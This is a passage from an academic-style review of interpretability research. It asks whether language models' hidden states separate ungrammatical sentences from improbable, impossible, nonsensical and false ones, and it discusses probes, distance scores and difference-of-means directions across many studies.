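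In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) have since compared human responses with much larger models, testing 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. They converted hidden states at inner layers directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. Probabilities from earlier layers best predicted how long people looked at a word, while those from later layers generally predicted the N400 better. They could not confirm that the P600 also fits this pattern, in which fast responses match early layers and slow ones match late layers.

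Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that early layers' probabilities resemble those of a simple model that sees only the previous word, and that later layers make more use of context. This suggests another explanation for the RoBERTa result. The errors in "casseroles disgusts" and "won't eating" are visible from two adjacent words, but in the full version of the runway sentence, "laughed" is six words after "plane". Distance can't fully explain the result, though, because "Amanda was respected by some picture" belongs to a set that stood out in later layers, and its verb and noun are only three words apart. Syntax is not always associated with early layers, either. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes recent work in which deeper layers better predicted people's difficulty with complex syntax.

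### Do different errors share a signal?

Even if different errors affect different layers, later layers could still carry a signal common to all of them. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, used transfer tests to look for such a signal. They altered ordinary sentences in four ways, keeping the words the same apart from a verb ending. For example, "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" could become "a man wearing a scarf yellow rides a bike". For each type of change, they trained a small neural network to tell altered sentences from originals using the average hidden state at the model's last layer.

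The table gives the accuracy for BERT and for GenSen, an older kind of network. Guessing would score 50%. "Same" means the classifier trained on the type of change in that row, and "others" means it trained on a mixture of the other three.

| Change | Example | BERT, same | BERT, others | GenSen, same | GenSen, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective after noun | a scarf yellow | 83.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 55.5% |
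| Verb after object | a man a bike rides | 93.6% | 83.6% | 87.8% | 60.6% |
| Subject and object swapped | a bike rides a man | 81.2% | 72.6% | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| Agreement error | a man ride a bike | 87.5% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 54.7% |

GenSen's hidden states contained information about each error, but most of it was specific to that error. With BERT, the classifier kept more than half of its improvement over guessing when tested on a type of error it had never seen. RoBERTa also showed substantial transfer between individual types of error. Wu and Ettinger took this transfer as evidence of a general signal of oddity, alongside signals for particular errors.

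The swapped sentences are the most relevant to the difference between ill-formed text and other failures because they can be absurd without being ungrammatical. "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man", for example, follows English rules of word order and agreement. A classifier trained only on ungrammatical changes still recognised such sentences fairly well, so the general signal seems to cover nonsense as well as bad grammar.

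Mistakes on unaltered text also suggest a shared signal. Wu and Ettinger gave 10,000 new, unaltered sentences to the three classifiers trained on changes in word order. With BERT, each wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 4.9% of them. Two or more classifiers flagged 28.6% of the sentences that at least one flagged, compared with about 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. The sentences that all three flagged included fragments and convoluted constructions, such as "Fireworks, animals woven of fire and women dancing with flames".

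Word position is a simpler explanation for some of the classifiers' accuracy, but not all of it. When Wu and Ettinger removed function words such as "a" and "the", accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so rough word order was enough to catch some of the changes. Word order can't explain the 71.3% accuracy on agreement errors, which leave it intact. Low string probability is harder to rule out, because all four changes make a sentence less probable. Wu and Ettinger acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate a signal of anomaly from one of improbability. They didn't test false statements.

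### Distance scores in newer models

More recent work uses Mahalanobis distance mainly to detect unreliable or unfamiliar text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures how far each layer's hidden states are from those on a trusted set of examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines guard models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, with this distance and string probability. With Gemma 2 9B, adding both measures raised the average detection rate for misaligned examples by 7 percentage points. A high distance means only that a text is unlike the reference examples, so a harmful request or unusual spelling could produce one.

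In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing incorrect and false text. They measured how well distance identified poor answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, including trivia, mathematics and summarisation. Distances based on a whole answer's average hidden state usually did no better than random selection. Scoring each token separately worked better, especially at middle layers.

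Results depended heavily on the reference text and improved consistently when Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from good answers, instead of all the model's answers. This makes sense if wrong answers are common enough to look ordinary. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures separate distances from correct and incorrect answers, using features computed across the layers of Gemma 3 4B.

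Vazhentsev and colleagues' full method uses a regression trained to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers, so the method is partly a trained probe. They also tested it on individual claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B. Its AUC for detecting false claims was 0.647, little better than the 0.620 from the claim's probability alone. A more elaborate probability score reached 0.716, and adding the distances raised this to 0.750. The distances add some information about falsehood, but the test had no separate set of ungrammatical claims, so we can't tell from it whether bad grammar would also raise the score.

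## Probes trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences

A probe can be more selective than a distance score, because it learns which differences between hidden states are associated with bad grammar. Two studies fitted such probes and then checked what else they responded to. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared grammar with plausibility and string probability. Li and Kim (2026) compared it with 26 other contrasts, 11 of them between true and false statements, so their study tests more directly whether grammar and truth share a signal.

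### Learning grammar from damaged text

Ungrammatical sentences with reliable labels are scarce, so Wang and colleagues made their own from 50,000 sentences in the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books. They damaged each sentence by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?", for example. To check the labels, they used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 5,000 originals and 5,000 damaged sentences. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged ones.

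The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(grammatical) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the layer whose probe did best on damaged sentences held back from training. That layer was always between about 31% and 63% of the way through the model.

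They then tested these probes on three sets of sentences with more natural errors. BLiMP is the set of 67,000 minimal pairs described earlier. CoLA has 10,657 single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, such as the unacceptable "Books were sent to each other by the students". SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences, including "The farmer near the clerks know many people". The table compares the probes with string probability, averaged over tokens so that long sentences are not at a disadvantage. Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals of all six models.

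| Test | Probe | String probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs ranked correctly | 80–88% | 75–80% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.55–0.71 | 0.49–0.56 |

The probes' advantage over string probability was larger on unpaired sentences, where string probability does badly because it also depends on the sentence's message. The advantage also varied between models. On BLiMP pairs, the probe beat string probability by about 13 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and by about one for OLMo 3 7B. On SyntaxGym, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap for OLMo 3 7B.

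String probability still did better than the probes on some kinds of error. In pairs that test ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in), it ranked 82–89% correctly, compared with 71–78% for the probes. On subject-verb agreement, the probes did better in five of the six models and equally well in the sixth.

Probes trained on damaged sentences such as "What his , Nelly?", which few people would write by accident, also recognise agreement errors. Probes trained on BLiMP transferred even better, detecting the damaged sentences with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Very different errors therefore seem to share a signal. But inserting random words also makes a sentence nonsensical and improbable, so these results alone don't show that the signal is about grammar.

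### Is the signal just plausibility or probability?

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The ranking reversed on these pairs, with string probability doing substantially better than the probes. If the probes detected strangeness in general, they should have done well here too. They may still respond to plausibility to some degree, because they could score below string probability but above chance.

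The probe scores and string probability also rank sentences differently. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.09 (Llama 3.2 1B on SyntaxGym) to 0.47 (OLMo 3 7B on CoLA).

The grammar probe appears to rely largely on something other than string probability, with which its scores correlate only weakly. If the probe were just a noisy measure of string probability, it should be worse than string probability at recognising grammar, but it was generally better. Giving the probe string probability as an extra input produced no consistent improvement. Hidden states do also contain information about string probability, since a linear regression on the last token's hidden state accounted for 51–68% of its variation, depending on the model.

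These results count against Katzir's claim that language models have no distinction between likelihood and grammaticality. They also suggest that asking a model about grammar, as he did with GPT-4, can underestimate its knowledge of grammar. When Wang and colleagues showed the same six models a few examples and asked whether each new sentence was grammatical, the answers were less accurate than the probes on every dataset. Some of that gap may come from difficulty with the task format, since base models are not trained to answer questions.

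Wang and colleagues also studied how the signal is spread through the model by training new probes on only a few selected numbers from the hidden states at all layers. About ten numbers were enough for a probe to work well on BLiMP. Randomly chosen numbers also worked to some extent, but they fell further behind the selected ones as the subsets became smaller. Many parts of the hidden states therefore carry some information about grammar, and a few carry much more than the rest.

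### Transfer to other languages

A probe trained on English might depend on particular English words. To test this, Wang and colleagues applied their English-trained probes to six other languages, using two Llama and two Gemma models. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish, and was higher than string probability's in every language. With Llama 3.2 1B, it was only 0.57 to 0.68. String probability still outperformed the probes on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models.

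Probes trained on languages other than English transferred poorly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the only model reported, their AUC on languages they had not been trained on was between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the model's training text. The probes' training data may also explain the poor transfer, because the English probes learned from artificially damaged text, while the others learned from existing collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

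Li and Kim also found that transfer between languages depends on the model. They trained probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In two Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on other sentences in the language being tested, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often. At least some models therefore have a signal for bad grammar that doesn't depend on English vocabulary.

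### One direction for many errors

Li and Kim used a simpler probe on a wider range of models. They tested 25 base models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each contrast, they took the difference-of-means direction θ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, usually from 1,600 examples, and repeated this with 100 random samples. Nearly all the tests used the last token's hidden state at the final layer, and they did not search for the layer where the probe worked best.

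A probe "succeeded" on a test if its accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels, and the difference was statistically significant. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so about 55% can count as a success. Even in the five models with the strongest grammar signals, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English. The figures of 55.9% and 11.2% quoted earlier are shares of tests passed and are a poor guide to how accurate the probes were.

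Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40 to see whether different errors share a direction. Each dataset covers a narrow contrast, such as agreement between a verb and an irregular plural noun. The share of successful tests ranged from 7.81% in the smallest model to 94.38% in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding tests between datasets about the same grammatical phenomenon lowered this share by only about 2 percentage points on average, so most of the transfer was between different kinds of error. Probes were still about 7 points more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, which suggests that each kind of error also has its own signal.

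Probes could detect a grammatical error from the hidden state at the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", but not from the hidden state at the word before. Probes fitted at the end of the sentence transferred to more kinds of error, but probes fitted at the erroneous word were more accurate when they did transfer.

Li and Kim don't know why a model trained only to predict text would develop a common direction for bad grammar. They suggest that grammatical errors may cluster in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues explain truth directions in a similar way, proposing that false statements cluster. The training data of the Pythia and OLMo models is public, so researchers could check whether grammatical errors cluster there.

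### Controls for improbable and implausible sentences

Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a difference-of-means direction could represent string probability instead of grammaticality. To rule this out, Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on string probability would then classify improbable sentences as grammatical, so it should perform at or below chance on ordinary test sentences.

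Accuracy hardly changed: the largest drop for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and the largest gain was 6.12. Samples that exaggerated the usual relationship, with probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, made just as little difference. Except in the smallest models, nearly all the probes that succeeded with ordinary samples also succeeded with the misleading ones.

This control varies the probability of whole sentences, but a fairly probable sentence may still contain one word that is very improbable in its position. The control therefore makes it unlikely that the probes measure overall string probability, but they could still be responding to a single improbable word.

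Another control used SCaMP, a benchmark that has both a plausible and an implausible version of each grammar test. Every sentence in the implausible version violates a selectional restriction, whether or not it is grammatical. For example, an implausible test might pair "the lantern eats the sandwich" with "the lantern eat the sandwich". A probe that only separated normal sentences from odd ones would classify both as odd, so it could not identify the ungrammatical one.

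Li and Kim trained probes on the plausible sentences and tested them on both the plausible and implausible versions. Accuracy was on average 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and no model's drop exceeded 4.34 points. About 90% of the probes that succeeded on a plausible test also succeeded on the matching implausible one, so the grammar signal is still present in sentences that make no sense.

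The test is less able to rule out a probe that adds up different kinds of oddity. Such a probe would still score "the lantern eat the sandwich", which has two faults, as worse than "the lantern eats the sandwich", which has one. Whether it would also classify both correctly depends on its threshold. Li and Kim subtract an average hidden state before classifying. If they computed that average separately for each dataset, the threshold for implausible sentences would fall between one fault and two, and the probe would pass the test.

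The dispute over selectional restrictions also affects the results, because the study labels violations of them inconsistently. In SCaMP, a sentence that violates one can count as grammatical, but 2 of the 40 BLiMP datasets consist of violations like "Amanda was respected by some picture" and count them as ungrammatical. Two datasets are too few to change the averages much, but they could produce some apparent overlap between grammar and plausibility.

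### Grammar against 26 other contrasts

To compare grammaticality with other properties, Li and Kim used three groups of datasets. Six came from *Shades of Zero*, and each contrasts two of its four categories of events (probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable). Nine used people's ratings of grammatical sentences, such as how easy to picture or emotionally arousing they are. The other 11 came from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and contrast true and false statements. These include statements about city locations, number comparisons and Spanish-to-English translations, as well as negated statements.

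Li and Kim tested grammar probes on these 26 datasets and fitted a probe to each of the 26 to test it on grammar.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | Successful tests, average over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Grammar | 55.9% |
| Grammar | 26 other contrasts | 11.2% |
| 26 other contrasts | Grammar | 11.5% |
| Truth | Truth | not reported |

Probes transfer between grammar and the other contrasts much less often than within grammar, but they sometimes do. Few of these successes should be due to chance, because Li and Kim set the 5-point margin to exclude noise after finding that probes fitted to the word before an error differed from shuffled-label probes by less than 3 points. They conclude that their grammar direction mixes a dominant signal for grammar with a weaker one for general acceptability.

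Almost all the overlap was in a few of the 26 datasets. Li and Kim show which ones only in a heat map for GPT-2 Large, the model with the most transfer, and don't report separate success rates for truth, plausibility and the rated properties. The 11.2% could therefore come mainly from implausible events, with hardly any transfer to truth, or mainly from a few truth datasets.

The averages limit how common transfer between grammar and truth could be. Truth accounts for 11 of the 26 datasets, so if all of the grammar probes' successes had been on truth datasets, they would have succeeded on 11.2% × 26/11, or about 26%, of the truth tests. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 27% for truth probes tested on grammar. Even at these maximums, transfer between grammar and truth would be less than half as common as transfer within grammar.

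Success rates can miss some kinds of overlap, though. If a grammar probe consistently labelled true statements ungrammatical and false ones grammatical, its accuracy would be far below 50%. This would be clear evidence of a shared direction with the sign reversed, but it would count as a failure under Li and Kim's criterion. Such reversals occur between truth datasets. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones.

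A shift in the scores could also hide overlap, because it can lower a probe's accuracy without affecting its AUC. Subtracting each dataset's own average would largely prevent this, but Li and Kim say only that they average over hidden states of the same token. Reporting the AUC for each pair of datasets would reveal both reversals and shifts.

### Removing the shared part

A grammar probe might work because its direction overlaps with that of another property. Li and Kim tested this by using the projection formula given earlier to remove the part of the grammar direction θ that lies along the other property's direction φ. The new direction, θ_φ, is perpendicular to φ, so moving a hidden state along φ doesn't change its score along θ_φ.

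They first set φ to the average of all 26 directions for the other contrasts. Averaging could dilute a property that matters in only a few datasets, so they also tried the one direction of the 26 most similar to θ. Success rates and accuracy on grammar barely changed in either case, and the largest effects were again in the smallest models.

As a control, Li and Kim subtracted from each probe its projection onto the average of 26 randomly chosen directions for other grammatical contrasts. The probes could then no longer separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This shows that the method can remove a signal when the directions share one, and it is also good evidence for a common grammar direction.

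The other properties have a small effect partly because subtracting a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe can't change the probe much. If the cosine similarity between θ and φ is c, the length of θ_φ is √(1 − c²) times the length of θ. With a cosine of 0.2, 98% of the length remains, and with a cosine of 0.5, about 87% remains. The result therefore confirms that none of the 26 directions alone accounts for the grammar signal, but it adds little to the evidence from the low transfer rates.

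Neither version removes everything that grammar shares with the other contrasts. Subtracting one direction leaves any overlap with the other 25, and subtracting the average can miss properties whose directions cancel out, as might happen with affirmative and negated truth datasets. A stricter test would remove all 26 directions at once. It would also need a control that removes 26 unrelated directions, to check that any loss of accuracy came from the properties themselves.

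### Would a truth probe work at the final layer?

Low transfer from grammar to truth is evidence of separate signals only if the final layer has a linear truth signal. If that signal were absent or weak, grammar probes would fail on the truth datasets however the model represented truth at other layers. One could check for this signal by training a truth probe on one dataset and testing it on another, at the same layer and in the same models. Li and Kim do not report such a test, so their comparison has no truth figure equivalent to the 55.9% for grammar.

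Truth probes can transfer very well under other conditions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results from *The Geometry of Truth* with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. In Llama 2 13B, difference-of-means probes fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities were 96% accurate on negated statements about translations. In Llama 2 70B, they were 99% accurate. The wording classifier was 50% accurate. But transfer can fail even between two truth datasets on the same topic. Probes fitted only to affirmative statements about cities were 75% accurate on negated ones in the smaller model and 37% accurate in the larger.

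Li and Kim's probes are at a disadvantage in a comparison with Marks and Tegmark's. Marks and Tegmark chose a layer by checking which hidden states affected the model's output, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark also found that truth probes transfer better in larger models, but only 2 of Li and Kim's 25 models have at least 13 billion parameters, and 8 have fewer than a billion.

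The closest evidence about the final layer comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. They computed difference-of-means truth directions for six topics, including animals, cities and companies, from the last token at the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The cosine similarities between topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, far above what random directions would give, so the topics share part of their truth direction at that layer. When the prompt also asked whether the statement was correct, the similarities rose to between 0.73 and 0.85. Li and Kim used only base models and gave them only the bare sentences, so the truth directions in their models may agree less across topics.

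Studies that probe every layer also suggest that truth can still be detected in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards, and that their directions became more alike in later layers. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes at each layer of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the cities dataset, one of the 11 that Li and Kim used, rose sharply in the lower layers and then remained stable. Both studies trained their probes by optimisation, which can find a signal that a difference of means would miss. The final layer is also probably not the best layer to probe. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that truth probes are often most accurate in the middle layers.

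Some of the truth datasets may also be too hard for the models. Jin and colleagues tested how well three instruction-tuned models could judge the statements in three of the datasets that Li and Kim used. On average, the models correctly judged 92% of the statements about cities, but only 71% of those in Counterfact, a set of altered facts, and 65% of those in CommonClaim, a set of general claims. Many of Li and Kim's models are smaller and older and have probably learned fewer facts. If a model hasn't learned whether a statement is true, a grammar probe will fail to classify it as true or false even if grammar and truth share a direction.

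Simple facts about cities are therefore the best test of transfer between grammar and truth. The larger of Li and Kim's models probably carry a truth signal for these facts at the final layer, so if grammar probes fail to transfer there too, that would be evidence that the models represent grammar and truth separately. For the smallest models and the harder datasets, a failure to transfer is only weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

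## Directions that separate unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

"Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" follows the rules of word order and agreement but makes no sense. A model could treat such a sentence as bad grammar, as a falsehood, or just as very unlikely text. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in hidden states that separate nonsense from events that are only unlikely or impossible.

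Lepori and colleagues took their sentences from *Shades of Zero* and kept four of its categories: probable events ("chilling a drink using ice"), improbable ones ("using snow"), impossible ones ("using fire") and inconceivable ones ("using yesterday"). An impossible event could happen in a world with different laws of nature, but it makes no sense to ask whether an inconceivable one is possible in any world. All the inconceivable sentences violate a selectional restriction. They left out the fifth category, ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using onto", so their results don't show where bad grammar would fall among the other four.

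### One direction for each pair of categories

To compare two categories, such as probable and impossible, they ran the "ice" sentence and the "fire" sentence through the model separately. They recorded the hidden state of the final full stop at one layer, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the result over all n openings:

v = (1/n) Σ (h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence))

They call v a modal difference vector, where "modal" means concerned with possibility. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is a difference-of-means direction like the ones Li and Kim used for grammar. Both sentences in each pair share an opening, so the subtraction largely cancels out their common subject matter.

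Four categories form six pairs, each with its own vector. At any one layer, if the averages cover the same openings, the vector for probable minus improbable plus the vector for improbable minus impossible equals the vector for probable minus impossible. Three of the vectors therefore determine the other three, so finding six working vectors is not evidence of six separate signals.

The best layer could differ between pairs of categories. To choose it, Lepori and colleagues divided the sentence pairs into five parts, built the vector from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once. They kept the layer with the highest accuracy, or the middle one if several tied, and then rebuilt the vector from all the sentence pairs.

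To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's hidden state lay further along the vector. Random guessing would score 50%. Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one alone, because it needs no threshold.

They compared the vectors with three other ways of ranking the same pairs, based on string probability, random directions, and principal components, which are the directions along which the hidden states of ordinary Wikipedia text vary most. They tested eleven models from 2019 to 2025, with up to 13 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2.

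### New sentences and misleading pairs

The *Shades of Zero* sentences cover a narrow range of events. The impossible events break physical laws, and the inconceivable ones use an abstract noun where a concrete one is needed. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the vectors on three other sets of sentences. One, by Goulding and colleagues, includes biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. The other two include nonsensical sentences in which an inanimate thing does something only a person can do.

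These two sets also include pairs designed to make simpler methods fail. A set by Kauf et al. (2023) has pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so word choice alone can't distinguish them. In a set by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, the nonsensical sentence contains the word that better fits the topic. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, while "funded by the traveler" is only odd.

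In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed string probability on every pair of categories in the new sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also outperformed the principal components and random directions on average. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the vectors were about 85% accurate even for categories as similar as improbable and impossible.

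The topic-related pairs are the best evidence that the vectors are more than a measure of string probability. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance on such pairs. The models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer". String probability was also a poor guide to pairs of this kind in Lepori and colleagues' models, while the modal difference vectors ranked the sentences reliably. Principal components did well on these pairs too, so a direction can rank them correctly without having anything to do with possibility. But principal components failed on the word-order pairs, and only the modal difference vectors did well on both kinds.

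The labels are open to dispute. Michaelov and colleagues call the brake sentence impossible, but Lepori and colleagues classify sentences like it as inconceivable.

Abstract nouns could explain part of the result. In the sentences that define the vectors, the inconceivable endings are words like "yesterday" and "sigh", while the other endings mostly name physical things. A direction that encoded only whether the last noun was abstract would separate these sentences without encoding whether they made sense. That direction would fail on "The laptop bought the teacher", where both nouns are concrete, so abstractness can't fully explain how the vectors separate inconceivable events from probable and improbable ones.

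It could still explain the vector that separates impossible events from inconceivable ones. None of the three new sets contains both categories, so Lepori and colleagues tested this vector only on further sentences from *Shades of Zero*. Their results therefore don't show whether models have a general signal that distinguishes nonsense from impossibility.

### The change at about 2 billion parameters

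In the six smaller models, the vectors transferred less well to new sentences, and string probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that small models have no single direction that covers both misplaced abstract nouns and inanimate things acting like people.

Brown University says the vectors start to emerge above 2 billion parameters. This is slightly too strong, because smaller models could already separate inconceivable events from the rest within *Shades of Zero*. The sharp improvement was in transfer to other sentences. Size may not be the only cause, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which is older than the other models and was trained on much less text. None of the eleven models has between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, so the change could occur anywhere in that range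 or slightly above it.

### Which distinctions come first

Lepori and colleagues also traced when each distinction appears, using snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, successive layers of the larger models, and models of increasing size. All three comparisons gave the same order:

1. Inconceivable events separate from the other categories.
2. Probable events separate from impossible ones.
3. Probable events separate from improbable ones.
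4. Improbable events separate from impossible ones.

This broadly matches the order in which output probabilities separated the same categories during training. Hu and colleagues found no substantial change in those probabilities with model size, but the directions in hidden states did change with size.

Impossible and inconceivable events are neighbours on a scale from likely to unlikely, but they separate before probable and impossible events do. A single scale of this kind would not obviously produce that order, because categories at opposite ends should separate first and neighbours last. The sizes of the steps in surprisal don't explain the order either. Improbable and impossible events were the last to separate in the hidden states, yet in Llama 3 70B the step in surprisal from improbable to impossible endings was larger than the step from probable to improbable or from impossible to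 inconceivable. This comparison is rough because the surprisals and hidden states come from different models.

A better explanation is that the distinctions require different kinds of knowledge. A model can learn from word patterns that "yesterday" rarely follows "using", and it can represent "yesterday" as abstract before it represents what the sentence describes. Separating snow from fire requires knowledge of what each does to a drink. Lepori and colleagues likewise suggest that models first learn statistical traces of selectional restrictions. In RoBERTa, most selectional violations stood out later than agreement errors, so nonsense may stand out first here only because the comparison includes no ungrammatical sentences.

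### Where people disagree

Researchers assigned each sentence to one of the four categories, but people don't always agree with those labels. To test whether hidden states reflect this disagreement, Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence by its position along three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses these scores to predict the share of people who chose each category, and tested it on sentences not used in the fitting.

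The table shows some of their examples, all beginning "Someone is about to". The first two columns of numbers give predictions from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states and from its string probabilities.

| Event | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from string probability | People who called it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
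| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Across three sets of human judgements, the vectors generally predicted people's answers better than string probability did. The vectors had an advantage because they provide three numbers per sentence instead of one. But three principal components or three random directions also predicted the answers less well than the vectors, so the extra numbers don't fully explain the result.

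Removing any one of the three vectors significantly worsened predictions of how people sorted sentences into four categories. This is further evidence against a single scale of oddity. For two simpler judgements, whether an event was possible and whether a sentence was total nonsense, removing one vector made no significant difference.

Where people were evenly split between "impossible" and "improbable", a regression fitted to their answers also assigned about 50%. In Brown University's press release, Lepori attributes these probabilities to the models. The hidden states contain enough information to predict where people will disagree, but this doesn't show that the model itself is undecided.

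### Ratings of likelihood, imagery and grammar

To interpret the three vectors, Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' positions along them with human ratings. People had rated how likely the *Shades of Zero* events were, and had rated a separate set of 2,000 short, varied sentences for properties such as grammaticality, emotional tone and how easy they were to picture.

The probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely the event was, and less with the other ratings. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to picture and how strongly it evoked physical objects or places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that imagination may help people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. For example, people can picture pouring a drink over a fire, but not over yesterday. The ratings fit the simpler explanation equally well, because sentences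 full of abstract nouns are also hard to picture.

The improbable–impossible vector was harder to interpret because it correlated not only with likelihood and ease of picturing, but also with ratings of whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. The vector may carry some information about bad grammar, but people may also rate a senseless sentence as less grammatical even when its syntax is fine. Lepori and colleagues did not separate the two ratings statistically. If nonsense and bad grammar shared a signal, we would expect the impossible–inconceivable vector to track grammaticality too, but it did so much less.

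Li and Kim's transfer tests don't settle the matter, because they report no separate success rate for the six contrasts drawn from these four categories. If all the grammar probes' successes outside grammar had been on these six, they would have succeeded on about 49% of them, not far below the 55.9% for transfer within grammar. The true figure is probably lower, but the average allows for much more overlap between grammar and nonsense than between grammar and truth.

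### Impossible events and false statements

These sentences describe generic events involving "someone" or "the teacher". None makes a false claim about a particular fact, like "Rome is the capital of France". "Someone chilled a drink using fire" is arguably false, but only because the event is impossible. A vector that separates it from "Someone chilled a drink using snow" could therefore reflect either falsehood or impossibility.

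The sentence about Rome is false but not impossible, since Rome could have been the capital of France. Testing the improbable–impossible vector on such statements would show whether it also responds to ordinary falsehood. Li and Kim fitted directions for both contrasts, but they report only how each relates to grammar.

### Steering towards nonsense

In an appendix, Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what a model writes. They gave 30 openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a", to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and pushed the models' hidden states away from probable events and towards one of the other three categories. They tried multiplying the vectors by 3 and by 5, and kept 5 because the results looked better.

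Without steering, Gemma continued this opening with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "new song" and "video game", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile" and "good thing". Lepori and colleagues then measured the text's surprisal, which is higher when the unsteered model gives the text a lower probability. Surprisal was lowest for the unsteered text and rose for text steered towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, in that order.

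The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it has weaknesses. Any damage to the model's output could raise surprisal, and they report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. They also multiplied every vector by the same number, so longer vectors changed the model's activations more. If the vector for inconceivable events was the longest, the order could partly reflect vector length.

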